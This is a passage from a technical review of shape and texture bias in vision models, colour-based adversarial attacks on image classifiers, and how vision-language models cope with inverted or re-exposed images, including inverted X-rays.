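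Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that smoothing and shuffling may remove different amounts of useful information, so the two drops in accuracy aren't comparable. They used a fixed set of hand-designed features to estimate how much each alteration reduced the differences between categories, and replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion of the picture. When they compared alterations that did similar damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from smoothing than from distortion, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. Matching the damage is a sound approach, but the result depends on how well those features measure it.

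The shape-bias score is also unreliable. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. In the paper's tests, people often disagreed about which texture many of the original images contained. With cleaner images and a different score, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost no preference. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background alone raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks as much as training on restyled images did.

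The evidence on colour is more consistent. In tests by both Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, most models lost less than 10% of their accuracy when photographs were converted to grey-scale. Models trained on ImageNet therefore don't seem to need hue very much, so polarity is more likely than hue to be the main cause of any failure on negatives. Removing hue is milder than reversing it, though, because a grey strawberry doesn't suggest a wrong answer the way a cyan one might.

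Many newer models rely more on shape. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blur and distortion. In Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test, a CLIP transformer and people both kept 76% of their accuracy, while an ordinary vision transformer kept 64%. Kim and colleagues found a bias toward shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP and of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision models still rely more on texture when small images contain conflicting cues, and that using language to guide their training shifts them toward shape.

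Vision-language models show a moderate shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a bias of about 53% to 74% when the models chose from a list of categories. Changing the wording of the prompt could move the bias anywhere between 49% and 72%.

Two studies revisit the older comparison of shape with colour. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave three models made-up names for simple objects. The models applied the names to objects of the same shape somewhat more often than to objects of the same colour. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five models an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the name still applied. Ratings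 stayed close to 7 after colour shifts in four of the five models, and fell sharply after changes to the object's parts. Ratings from 30 people followed a similar pattern.

These results make it less likely that unusual colours alone would mislead a current model. They are only weak evidence about negatives, because none of these tests systematically reversed light and dark.

### Limits of the small-scale experiments

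Hosseini's group used tiny images and networks with at most nine weight layers. Their best network classified about 80% of regular CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, far fewer than current models do. The most impressive transfer, from letters to digits, was between two collections of single bright characters on plain backgrounds. The group did not test whether training on negatives from one photograph collection helps a network classify negatives from another.

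The result for batch normalisation may not apply to transformers, which usually have layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation rescales the responses to each image using that image's own statistics, so it still adjusts at test time. If shifted statistics were the problem, layer normalisation should help at least as much as batch normalisation. Repeating the missing-class experiment with a transformer would be an easy way to test this.

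Evidence from other transformations is mixed on whether invariance transfers between classes. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reports that networks trained on as few as 50 computer-made objects from 10 classes remained invariant on new classes, with about 90% accuracy in a five-way choice for every transformation except viewpoint changes. The networks usually had to train on the specific transformation, but invariance to contrast carried over to brightness and vice versa.

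*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) found that invariances transfer poorly when some classes have many images and others only a few. Networks were much less invariant on the small classes, even when training compensated for the imbalance. In the experiments on negatives, the class trained without negatives had as many regular images as the others. A rare class in a large, uneven dataset would probably gain less from the negatives of common classes than the tenth digit did.

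## Attacks that search for a damaging colour change

An attacker can't adjust colour inversion. In 2018 Hosseini and Poovendran replaced it with shifts of hue and saturation, which an attacker can set to any amount. Later attacks search through many other kinds of recolouring, and some of the newest generate an entirely new image.

### One hue shift and one saturation shift

The 2018 attack converts an image to HSV, adds one number (δH) to the hue of every pixel, and adds another (δS) to every saturation. With all three quantities scaled from 0 to 1, the new values are

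new hue = (hue + δH) mod 1

new saturation = clip(saturation + δS, 0, 1)

new value = value

The "mod 1" makes hue wrap around the colour wheel, and "clip" cuts saturation off at 0 and 1.

A third of a turn in hue changes the orange pixel used earlier, (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), to green, (0.3, 0.9, 0.5). Lowering the saturation by 0.3 as well gives a paler green, (0.57, 0.9, 0.68). Half a turn from the original orange, with no change in saturation, gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.9), which is the same as inverting only the hue. The search therefore includes hue inversion but never the full negative, because a negative also changes the value.

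Hosseini and Poovendran kept the value fixed because they thought it carried the object's structure, and they relied on people's tendency to classify by shape more than by colour. They used a single shift for the whole image because separate random shifts for each pixel produce visible noise. Fixing the value does not fully protect the structure, though, because a hue shift can still reverse some edges in luma.

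On each try, a program randomly draws a hue shift from anywhere on the colour wheel and a saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and widens steadily over 1,000 tries. It stops at the first pair of shifts that changes the classifier's prediction. The range starts narrow because large saturation shifts make a picture look grey or garish. The attacker needs only the classifier's predictions, not its weights.

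On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a network that Madry and colleagues had hardened against small perturbations fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

Hosseini and Poovendran also tried to make VGG16 give particular wrong answers, and succeeded 35.4% of the time. Each image has nine wrong classes, so an attacker could push an image into about three of them on average (0.354 × 9 ≈ 3.2). Changing two numbers is enough to cause an error, but it gives the attacker little control over which wrong class results.

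### Average and worst case

On the first try the saturation range is still zero, so the image gets only a random hue shift. This changed the network's answer on a little over 14% of images. Testing each image with one random hue shift would therefore give an accuracy of about 80%, and the network would look fairly robust. The full search reduced the same network's accuracy to 5.7%.

Suppose every try had the same 14% chance of fooling the network on every image, independently of the other tries. After n tries the attacker would have fooled the network on a share of

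1 − 0.86ⁿ

of the images. This is 53% after 5 tries, 95% after 20, and all but about three in ten million after 100. In fact the network still classified 5.7% of the test images correctly after 1,000 tries, or about 6% of those it had got right at the start. The later tries also changed saturation, which should have made them more damaging. So the chance of failure can't be the same for every image.

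The 14% figure is an average, so it gives little information about the worst case. If 14% of images failed at every hue and the rest at none, accuracy would not fall further after the first try. If every image failed at 14% of hues, a long enough search would bring accuracy to zero. Only a search can distinguish these cases.

Most of the images that survived the search probably had very few harmful shifts, or none. An image that failed on 1% of shifts would survive 1,000 random draws about 4 times in 100,000, and one that failed on 0.1% would survive about 37% of the time. These figures treat the saturation range as fixed, which is a simplification.

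*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) examined this variation by running a different random colour attack 500 times on each of 13 ImageNet photographs. Some photographs fooled a ResNet-50 network in every run, usually after few tries, and others did not. Most runs on the same photograph ended in the same wrong class, so the random colours seem to matter less than which class the photograph was already close to.

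The ImageNet networks that beat people on opposite-hue pictures were tested on only one fixed colour change per image, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate they would be against an attack that searches for a damaging change.

### Why training on small perturbations did not help

Madry and colleagues used adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the most damaging perturbation within a small limit, adds it to the training image, and adjusts the weights so that the network still gives the correct label. This trains the network to give the same label everywhere in a small box around each training image, but does not directly constrain its labels outside the box.

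Most hue shifts land far outside the box. When the orange pixel turns green, its red channel drops from 0.9 to 0.3, a change about 19 times the usual limit of 8/255. A hue shift keeps a pixel's largest channel value M and smallest value m but can change which channels have them, so a channel can change by as much as M − m. Only nearly grey pixels, whose channels are within 8/255 of one another, are certain to stay in the box.

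Shamsabadi and colleagues found that adversarial training could make a network more vulnerable to a colour attack. They attacked a ResNet-110 network that had been trained on CIFAR-10 using a loss that pushes the classes further apart. Their reimplementation of the 2018 attack succeeded on 89.6% of images, and on 96.6% after they added adversarial training. Adversarial training did lower the success rate of a standard norm-bounded attack, from 56.0% to 50.0%.

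Protection does carry over when the colour change is small. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) studies attacks that apply one function to every pixel, so all pixels of the same colour change in the same way. Hue shifts and colour inversion are both functions of this kind. The paper's attack, ReColorAdv, can use almost any smooth function, but it can move each colour only a limited distance.

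ReColorAdv lays a grid of points over the space of colours and gives each point a new colour. A colour between grid points gets a blend of the new colours at the eight nearest points. A penalty discourages neighbouring colours from moving in different directions, so if green gets lighter, yellow-green does too. The attack uses the gradient to adjust the new colours so that a wrong class scores higher. In the RGB version, each channel can change by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit. Inversion is far outside this range because it turns black into white.

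A second version limits changes in CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The TRADES network is a WideResNet, which has more filters per layer. The others are ResNet-32s.

| Network | Regular images | ReColorAdv, RGB | ReColorAdv, CIELUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Trained against pixel changes of 8/255 | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% |
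| TRADES, another defence against small pixel changes | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% |
| Trained against ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | 88.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary training, images converted to grey | 88.3% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

Both defences against small pixel changes worked better than training on ReColorAdv itself. The most likely reason for the difference from the 2018 result is the size of the colour change, although the networks and search methods also differ. But when Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with small pixel changes and slight warping of the image, the TRADES network's accuracy fell to 5.7%.

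In the last row, the attack worked almost as well even though the images were converted to grey, which removes all hue. ReColorAdv can make some colours lighter and others darker, which changes the contrast between regions of the grey picture. This result matters for explaining failures on negatives because, like the grey-scale traffic signs, it shows that a classifier can fail on changes in brightness alone.

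### Recolouring that tries to look natural

The 2018 attack applies the same colour shift to the whole image, including skin, grass and sky, so it can produce purple faces, whereas later attacks were more selective.

ColorFool, the attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues, uses a segmentation network to divide the image into regions. It leaves people unchanged. Plants, sky and water get random colours from ranges that viewers consider natural, and everything else, such as a wall or a curtain, can take any colour. ColorFool makes these changes in the Lab colour space, which has one channel for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. It never changes the lightness. The colour shifts start small and grow with each try.

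Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ColorFool succeeded on 91.7% of images, compared with 88.9% for the 2018 attack. Without the rules about natural colours it succeeded on 94.8%, so the rules lowered its success rate by only about three points.

The cruder 2018 attack was better than ColorFool at fooling classifiers that the attacker had not searched against. The images it made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled ResNet-18 54.0% of the time, compared with 34.8% for ColorFool's images and 12.3% for those of a standard norm-bounded attack. Shamsabadi and colleagues think the 2018 attack did better because it recolours the whole image, including the parts that classifiers rely on most.

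Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, used a network that adds colour to grey photographs. The network takes the lightness of each pixel and a few colour hints, and predicts the remaining colours. Their attack, cAdv, keeps the lightness and adjusts the hints by gradient until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. cAdv supplies hints from the true colours where the network is confident about a colour, as with a grey road, and has more freedom to change colours where many are plausible, as with an umbrella.

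This made three ImageNet networks give the chosen answer on more than 99% of images. In the same paper, the 2018 attack succeeded on only 1.2%, far below the 35.4% on CIFAR-10. The drop is probably because two numbers give too little control to reach one particular class among 1,000.

Bhattad and colleagues also let the attack change the colouriser itself, without any hints. When the target class was "golf cart", the picture took on a green tint. When it was "tench", a fish, a grey road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the picture "tench" although a car was still visible. These are a few selected pictures, but they fit the idea that classifiers associate classes with the colours that usually surround their objects.

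ColorFool and cAdv leave lightness unchanged, yet they fool ImageNet networks nearly every time. Most such networks lose less than 10% of their accuracy on grey-scale photographs, so they can do without colour. Wrong colours can still mislead them, because a blue road gives evidence for a particular wrong class, whereas a grey one does not.

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE), an attack that changes colours with a piecewise-linear filter, much like the "curves" tool in a photo editor. ACE adjusts the filter's parameters, whereas ColorFool and the 2018 attack draw colours at random. Natural Color Fool, another attack from 2022, recolours each region of an image with colours that regions of the same kind have in a large photograph collection.

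### Editing attributes and generating pictures

Some attacks change what is in the picture. Bhattad and colleagues describe two from 2019, one by Joshi and colleagues and one by Qiu and colleagues, that edit attributes of a face such as glasses or a beard. Qiu's attack is called SemanticAdv, but Shamsabadi and colleagues use the same name for the 2018 hue-and-saturation attack, so a "SemanticAdv" row in a results table can refer to either.

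Jain and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a network that finds and labels cars, pedestrians and cyclists, by editing descriptions of street scenes and rendering the scenes again. They used gradients to choose how to change each setting in a description. Three people looked at the pictures to decide how far each setting could move before the scene looked unrealistic. The most damaging combinations of settings lowered the detector's mean average precision, a score that rises when it finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms, by 28 percentage points. In one scene, small shifts in the cars' positions and a visible change in their colour made the detector report pedestrians who weren't there.

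Text-to-image models let an attacker search over words. In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for describing an animal, with blanks for details such as colour, gesture, background and weather. A genetic algorithm filled in the blanks, kept the prompts whose pictures fooled the classifier most often, and recombined them.

A ResNet-101 classifier misclassified 4.1% of pictures from plain prompts, 36.5% of those from randomly filled templates, and 84.7% after the search. The last two figures are another example of the gap between average and worst case. Words such as "foggy" and "humid" often caused errors, and Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in real photographs.

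Other recent attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. DiffAttack changes the model's compressed version of a photograph while trying to preserve its layout. AdvPP draws new images from a distribution that favours pictures close in meaning to the original but likely to fool the classifier. ACA also changes the compressed version of a photograph, moving it in directions that increase the classifier's loss.

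### Whether people notice the change

One objection to all these attacks is that the pictures look altered. Papers that introduce attacks have often responded with automated quality scores or small user studies. Bhattad and colleagues, for example, showed workers an original and its recoloured version for three seconds and asked which was realistic. The workers chose the recoloured one 47.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell them apart. Bhattad and colleagues call this the average for cAdv, but it is the score of the best of the four versions of the attack in their table. The average of the four is 45.3%.

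Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to test the objection. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence. They checked by hand that none of the photographs had been visibly edited.

Participants recruited online had to pass a colour-blindness test, a comprehension check and hidden attention checks. The 346 people who qualified each rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 successful attack images, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw images from only one attack.

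| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, attack images | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Hue and saturation shift (2018) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

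Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data are strong enough to show that the gap in realism ratings between two sets of pictures is smaller than a set tolerance. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. They set the tolerance at 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between random groups of participants. All six attacks failed the test, and the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance.

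People rated the simple 2018 attack third of six, ahead of DiffAttack and the two newer colour attacks. But they rated only the pictures that had fooled the network. The 2018 attack fooled it on about one photograph in seven, and those photographs may have needed only mild colour shifts.

Fazlija and colleagues' figures suggest a trade-off between an attack's success and how well it escapes notice, although they conclude that the two are not correlated. Ranking the six attacks by success and by how modified their images looked gives a rank correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders. Six attacks are too few to be sure, but a seventh, tested later, fits the pattern. It fooled the network on only 3.6% of photographs, and its images had a mean rating of −0.52 for how modified they looked.

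SCOOTER judges cAdv much more harshly than the earlier user study did. One reason may be that the attack has to make larger changes to fool a hardened network. Another is that the instructions told participants to count unusual colouring as a modification and gave a grey-scale picture as an example, so the ratings measure what an alert viewer notices. Someone who isn't looking for edits would probably miss more of them.

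Automated scores were worse than people at judging how noticeable the colour changes were. A combined ranking from eight quality measures put Natural Color Fool first, although people found its changes the most obvious. The evidence that ColorFool's images look natural is also weak, because it comes from a different automated score, which rated its ImageNet images about as highly as the originals (5.24 against 5.23). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was more reliable. It rated about 90% or more of the colour-attack images as modified, but only 29% of AdvPP's.

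### Whether the label survives

SCOOTER measured only whether images look altered, not whether their correct label had changed. On average, none of the six attacks met Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, but the attacks' images can still be semantic adversarial examples if people recognise what they show.

In the 2018 results on CIFAR-10, the colour changes probably left the correct labels unchanged, so nearly all of the network's errors are probably real. None of the ten classes depends on colour, and people still recognise objects well after much harsher changes, including many objects shown in negative. ImageNet is less clear, because its 1,000 classes include lemons and oranges, and a hue shift could give a person good reason to hesitate between them.

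Diffusion attacks carry a larger risk of making the object unrecognisable to people. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's pictures as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. If people could no longer name the object, an answer that differs from the original label would not be an error. Settling this would take a test like the one with traffic signs, in which people choose the class of each altered picture.

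When there is no original image, the correct label is hard to determine. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, generate pictures directly from a text instruction and count an attack as successful if the classifier's answer falls in a set of labels that differ conceptually from the text. The boundary of this set is often vague, so they use a hierarchy of labels to define it. Zhu and colleagues used CLIP to check that the picture still matched the animal's name, so they relied on one model to check the label that another had got wrong.

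### Newer classifiers and newer attacks

The success rates from 2018 and 2019 are mostly for networks that are now old, and they depend heavily on the set-up. The 2018 attack succeeded on 88.9% of ImageNet images in tests by Shamsabadi and colleagues and on 14.2% in SCOOTER, both against a ResNet-50. In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues used an adversarially trained network and deliberately chose photographs that were easy for it to classify. Their results don't show how much each choice lowered the success rate, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that adversarial training protects large photographs better than small ones.

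Fazlija and colleagues also tested the successful attack images on four networks without adversarial training, three of which were vision transformers from 2021. The table shows accuracy.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-L | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift (2018) | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| cAdv | 74.5% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 79.2% |
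| Natural Color Fool | 65.6% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| DiffAttack | 52.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| AdvPP | 85.5% | 91.3% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| ACA | 26.6% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 30.4% |

The transformers did better than the ResNet-50 against nearly every attack, most clearly against Natural Color Fool. The hue and saturation shifts hardly transferred, so a shift that fools one network is usually harmless to another. ACA did the most damage, but its pictures are also the least likely to still match their original label.

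The most recent work has moved back toward changes that are hard to see. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) search in the code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Rebuilding blurs the image, so they subtract the rebuilt original from the rebuilt altered image and add only the difference to the untouched photograph. The attack needs nothing from the classifier except its top answer.

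After 5,000 queries, the altered picture scored above 0.99 on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical. That score is automated, and SCOOTER found that none of 15 such measures reliably tracked people's ratings. Khine and colleagues report that the attack also defeats adversarially trained networks.

The accuracies in the table above are probably too high for the transformers, because Fazlija and colleagues searched only against the hardened ResNet-50 and then tested the transformers on the same images. An attacker who searched against a transformer directly would probably lower its accuracy further.

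## Vision-language models and images that arrive inverted

An image can reach a model as a negative even when nobody has attacked it. If software ignores one setting in an X-ray file, bones can come out black and air white. A thermal camera can show heat as either light or dark. Some systems that receive such images are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text.

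Most vision-language models process the image with a vision transformer. Its first step computes weighted sums of the pixel values in each patch, so the reflection formula for the first layer of a convolutional network applies here too. Usually no ReLU follows this step, so responses below zero are kept and the inverted image passes on as much information as the original. Whether the later layers can use that information depends on training.

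### Nine open models on negatives

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured how 49 kinds of image change affect open-weight vision-language models. Their main comparison covers nine models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with only a single letter.

Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench, which tests perception and reasoning about pictures, and 532 from MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro has professional-level questions in 30 subjects, including pharmacy and music, with ten options per question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average.

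| Change to the image | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Turned upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Inversion lowered MMBench scores about three times as much as removing the colour or swapping the channels, and about as much as turning the picture upside down. Saxena and colleagues call any drop above 10 points "catastrophic", and the drop from inversion was only just above that.

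They also report how individual answers changed, which can't be worked out from Hosseini and colleagues' totals for small classifiers. On MMBench, 12.1% of the answers were right on the regular image and wrong on the negative, and 1.7% were wrong on the regular image and right on the negative. (These figures imply a drop of 10.4 points, slightly more than the 10.1 in the paper's main table.) The models got 88.2% of the regular images right on average, so inversion made about one in seven correct answers wrong. How many of these errors are semantic adversarial examples depends on how well people answer the same questions from negatives, and the paper has no such test.

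### Visual gain

The drop on MMMU-Pro was only 1.4 points, and the paper's explanation is that perception depends on absolute colour relationships while reasoning does not. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that a model can answer some questions from the text alone, so inverting the image doesn't affect those answers.

To measure this, Saxena and colleagues also asked the questions with the images removed. They define

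visual gain = accuracy with the regular image − accuracy with no image

Adding images raised the average score on MMBench from about 41.5% to 88.2%, a gain of 46.7 points, and on MMMU-Pro from about 24.1% to 36.0%, a gain of 11.9 points. If inversion made the images useless but did not mislead the models, it could therefore lower the average scores by at most these amounts.

Dividing each drop by the visual gain puts the two tests on the same scale. Inversion removed 22% of the gain on MMBench (10.1 / 46.7) and 12% on MMMU-Pro (1.4 / 11.9). The raw drops differ by a factor of about seven, but these percentages differ by a factor of less than two, so most of the apparent difference comes from how little the models used the images on MMMU-Pro.

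The remaining factor of two could be partly chance. On MMMU-Pro, inversion turned 3.7% of answers from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right, or about 20 questions lost and 13 gained for a typical model. If each of those 33 changes were equally likely to go either way, losses and gains would often differ by 6 or more. Averaging over nine models reduces this noise, but by less than nine independent tests would, because every model answered the same 532 questions. The data do not firmly rule out a drop of about 2.6 points, which would match a 22% loss of the gain, instead of the 1.4 observed.

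Some evidence also supports the paper. Turning the picture upside down removed 22% of the visual gain on MMBench and 35% on MMMU-Pro, and mirroring removed 15% and 30%. Both flips removed a larger share on MMMU-Pro, while colour inversion removed a smaller one, so something about colour inversion seems to matter less there.

The explanation may be the kind of picture rather than the kind of thinking. Professional exam questions often come with diagrams, charts and printed text. Mirrored text is hard to read, but people have little trouble with words and geometric shapes in negative. Comparing the effects of colour inversion on diagrams and photographs within one collection would separate the two explanations.

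In the same paper, Saxena and colleagues warn against treating the small drops on MMMU-Pro as a sign of robustness. They also tested versions of two Qwen models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On unaltered MMMU-Pro images, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 43.5% and the larger one's from 35.2% to 50.0%, but both also lost more accuracy when the images were altered. Averaged over all 133 settings (many of the changes came in three strengths), the direct-answer versions lost almost nothing, while the reasoning versions lost 2.5 and 3.8 points. In the worst setting, the losses rose from 7.4 and 9.0 points to 19.1 and 23.1. These figures are not for inversion alone, but they suggest that better reasoning can make a model depend more on the image.

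### When the correct answer changes too

Part of the drop on MMBench may come from answers that no longer match the inverted images. Saxena and colleagues altered the images but kept the questions and answers fixed, and they describe no step that removed questions about colour. A model that correctly calls an inverted orange car blue would therefore be marked wrong.

Swapping the red and blue channels gives a rough upper limit on this effect. The swap changes the names of most colours, so it also makes the stored answer wrong for most questions about colour, yet it lowered the score by only 3.2 points. The limit isn't strict, because the swap leaves black, white, grey and pure green unchanged, whereas inversion exchanges black and white. Unless MMBench has many questions about those colours, changed answers explain at most about 3 of the 10.1 points, and the rest are real errors.

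Polarity is the most likely main cause of these errors, as with the grey-scale traffic signs. Overall brightness is an unlikely cause, because dimming the images to a tenth of their brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average (4.0 for the Qwen models). Hue can't explain most of the errors either, because removing it altogether lowered scores by only 3.2 points. A test on grey-scale negatives, which would separate the effect of polarity from that of hue, is missing.

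The benchmark also includes solarisation, a partial inversion that in its usual form inverts only the channel values above a threshold. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points with the threshold at 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, which inverts only the lightest tones, and by about 10.3 points with the threshold at 64, which inverts all but the darkest.

Solarisation turns white paper black and leaves black print black, so little remains except a thin outline. Full inversion loses no information, yet it did about as much harm as the strongest solarisation.

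Inversion therefore fits poorly with the paper's main conclusion, that vision-language models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Saxena and colleagues found the largest losses, up to 34 points, when they resampled or warped the images. They suggest that this disturbs the small patches a vision transformer works with, while changes of brightness or colour leave the layout within a patch intact. Inversion also leaves that layout intact, but it did more harm than most of the warping did at moderate strength.

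### Closed models and slight changes in exposure

The evidence on stronger, closed models concerns much milder changes. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made images slightly lighter or darker and checked whether a model's final answer changed, as part of a benchmark called VISFLIP. They shifted the images by 0.45 to 0.65 photographic stops in either direction, so the lighter versions had the equivalent of 37% to 57% more light. The questions were physics problems that take several steps of reasoning about a picture.

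| Model | Correct on regular images | Answer changed by at least one of 15 shifts | Average chance that one shift changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | 0.6% to 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% to 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | 3.2% to 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 4.2% to 62.4% |

The third column is a worst-case figure, because Jung and colleagues tried 15 random shifts on each image. It doesn't mean that a slightly darker photo changes Claude Opus 4.8's answer one time in five. The last column, calculated from the third, gives the range of possible rates for a single shift. At the low end, each affected image changed the answer on one of the 15 shifts, and at the high end on all 15.

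A model can also change its answer without losing a correct one, since it might have been wrong before the shift and right after, or wrong both times. GPT-5.5 got 6.8% of the regular images wrong. If its answers to all of those changed, then 2.8% of the images went from a right answer to a different one, and 90.4% stayed right under every shift. If none of those answers changed, 83.6% stayed right. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives between 70.1% and 78.3% staying right.

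For the two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, Jung and colleagues report that only about 30% of the changed answers were correct, so most changes did harm. They also repeated a whole experiment on an open model and got identical output. Closed models run on their makers' servers and often vary a little between runs, so some of the changes for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could have happened without any shift in exposure.

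A slight change to an image can alter the answer because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the next. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text for two nearly identical pictures until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, after which it reached different conclusions. The small change in the image mostly tipped choices that were already close. Jung and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two most probable tokens at each step and found that they were within 0.3 of each other at 93% of the points where the texts diverged, compared with 12% of other points.

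This is weak evidence about negatives, because an exposure shift keeps the lighter side of every edge lighter and so tests sensitivity to brightness rather than polarity. It does show that high accuracy on regular images doesn't guarantee stable answers, even for very capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and how well those handle full inversion remains an open question.

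### Colour as a clue

Other recent tests ask how much vision-language models use colour, and so how much a negative's reversed hues should matter to them.

*ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine vision-language models could read the numbers in 500 generated images modelled on the Ishihara test for colour blindness, in which coloured dots form a number against dots of other colours. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 34.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8%. Without the background dots, the same two models scored 96.6% and 80.8%, so they could read numbers made of dots.

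Twenty people with normal colour vision took a shorter test with ten of the full pictures and scored 89%. The best model got three of the ten right. The gap is large, though the models are now old and ten pictures is a small sample. The models did somewhat better on the colour sets with more contrast between number and background, which fits the idea that they rely on contrast more than on hue.

Colour can still affect how a model interprets a picture. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) rendered sentences as images and coloured some of the words. One example sentence calls a new system excellent and its design terrible. Four small open models classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, scored as +1, 0 and −1. The researchers tried 36 colourings of each of 100 short sentences and compared the average score with that for plain black text.

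With the most damaging colourings found over many tries, Qwen2-VL-7B's average score rose by 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue, and fell by 0.48 when the negative words were red. The effect depends heavily on the model, as the largest shifts for LLaVA-Mistral-7B were 0.03 and 0.01. The sentences mix praise and criticism, so it is hard to call either answer wrong.

Inverting such a page would turn red words cyan, green words magenta and the white background black. Ide and colleagues always used a white page, so their results concern the hue of the words, not the polarity of the text.

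A better way to test robustness to colour is to ask the same question about several recoloured versions of one picture. *ColorBench* (2025) does this with an original image and nine edited copies for each robustness item. It separates these items from its questions on colour perception and reasoning, which explicitly specify colours. Splitting the scores for inverted images in the same way would remove most of the doubt about changed answers in MMBench.

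### X-rays stored in reverse

Hospitals store X-rays in a file format called DICOM, which has a setting that records whether a higher stored number means a lighter or a darker pixel. According to *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a system for reading medical images, an X-ray with the less common setting, MONOCHROME1, appears as a photographic negative if the software ignores that setting. A developer can then, according to the paper, train a model on images "no radiologist would recognize" without noticing. That description is probably too strong for inversion alone, because the ribs, heart and lungs keep their outlines.

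Polarity matters more in a chest X-ray than in most photographs because doctors use brightness to make the diagnosis. Healthy lungs are mostly air and look dark, while pneumonia shows up as lighter patches. Inversion reverses this. A person who notices that the bones are black can allow for it, but a model that has learned to associate light patches in the lung with pneumonia could diagnose it in a healthy patient or miss it in a sick one.

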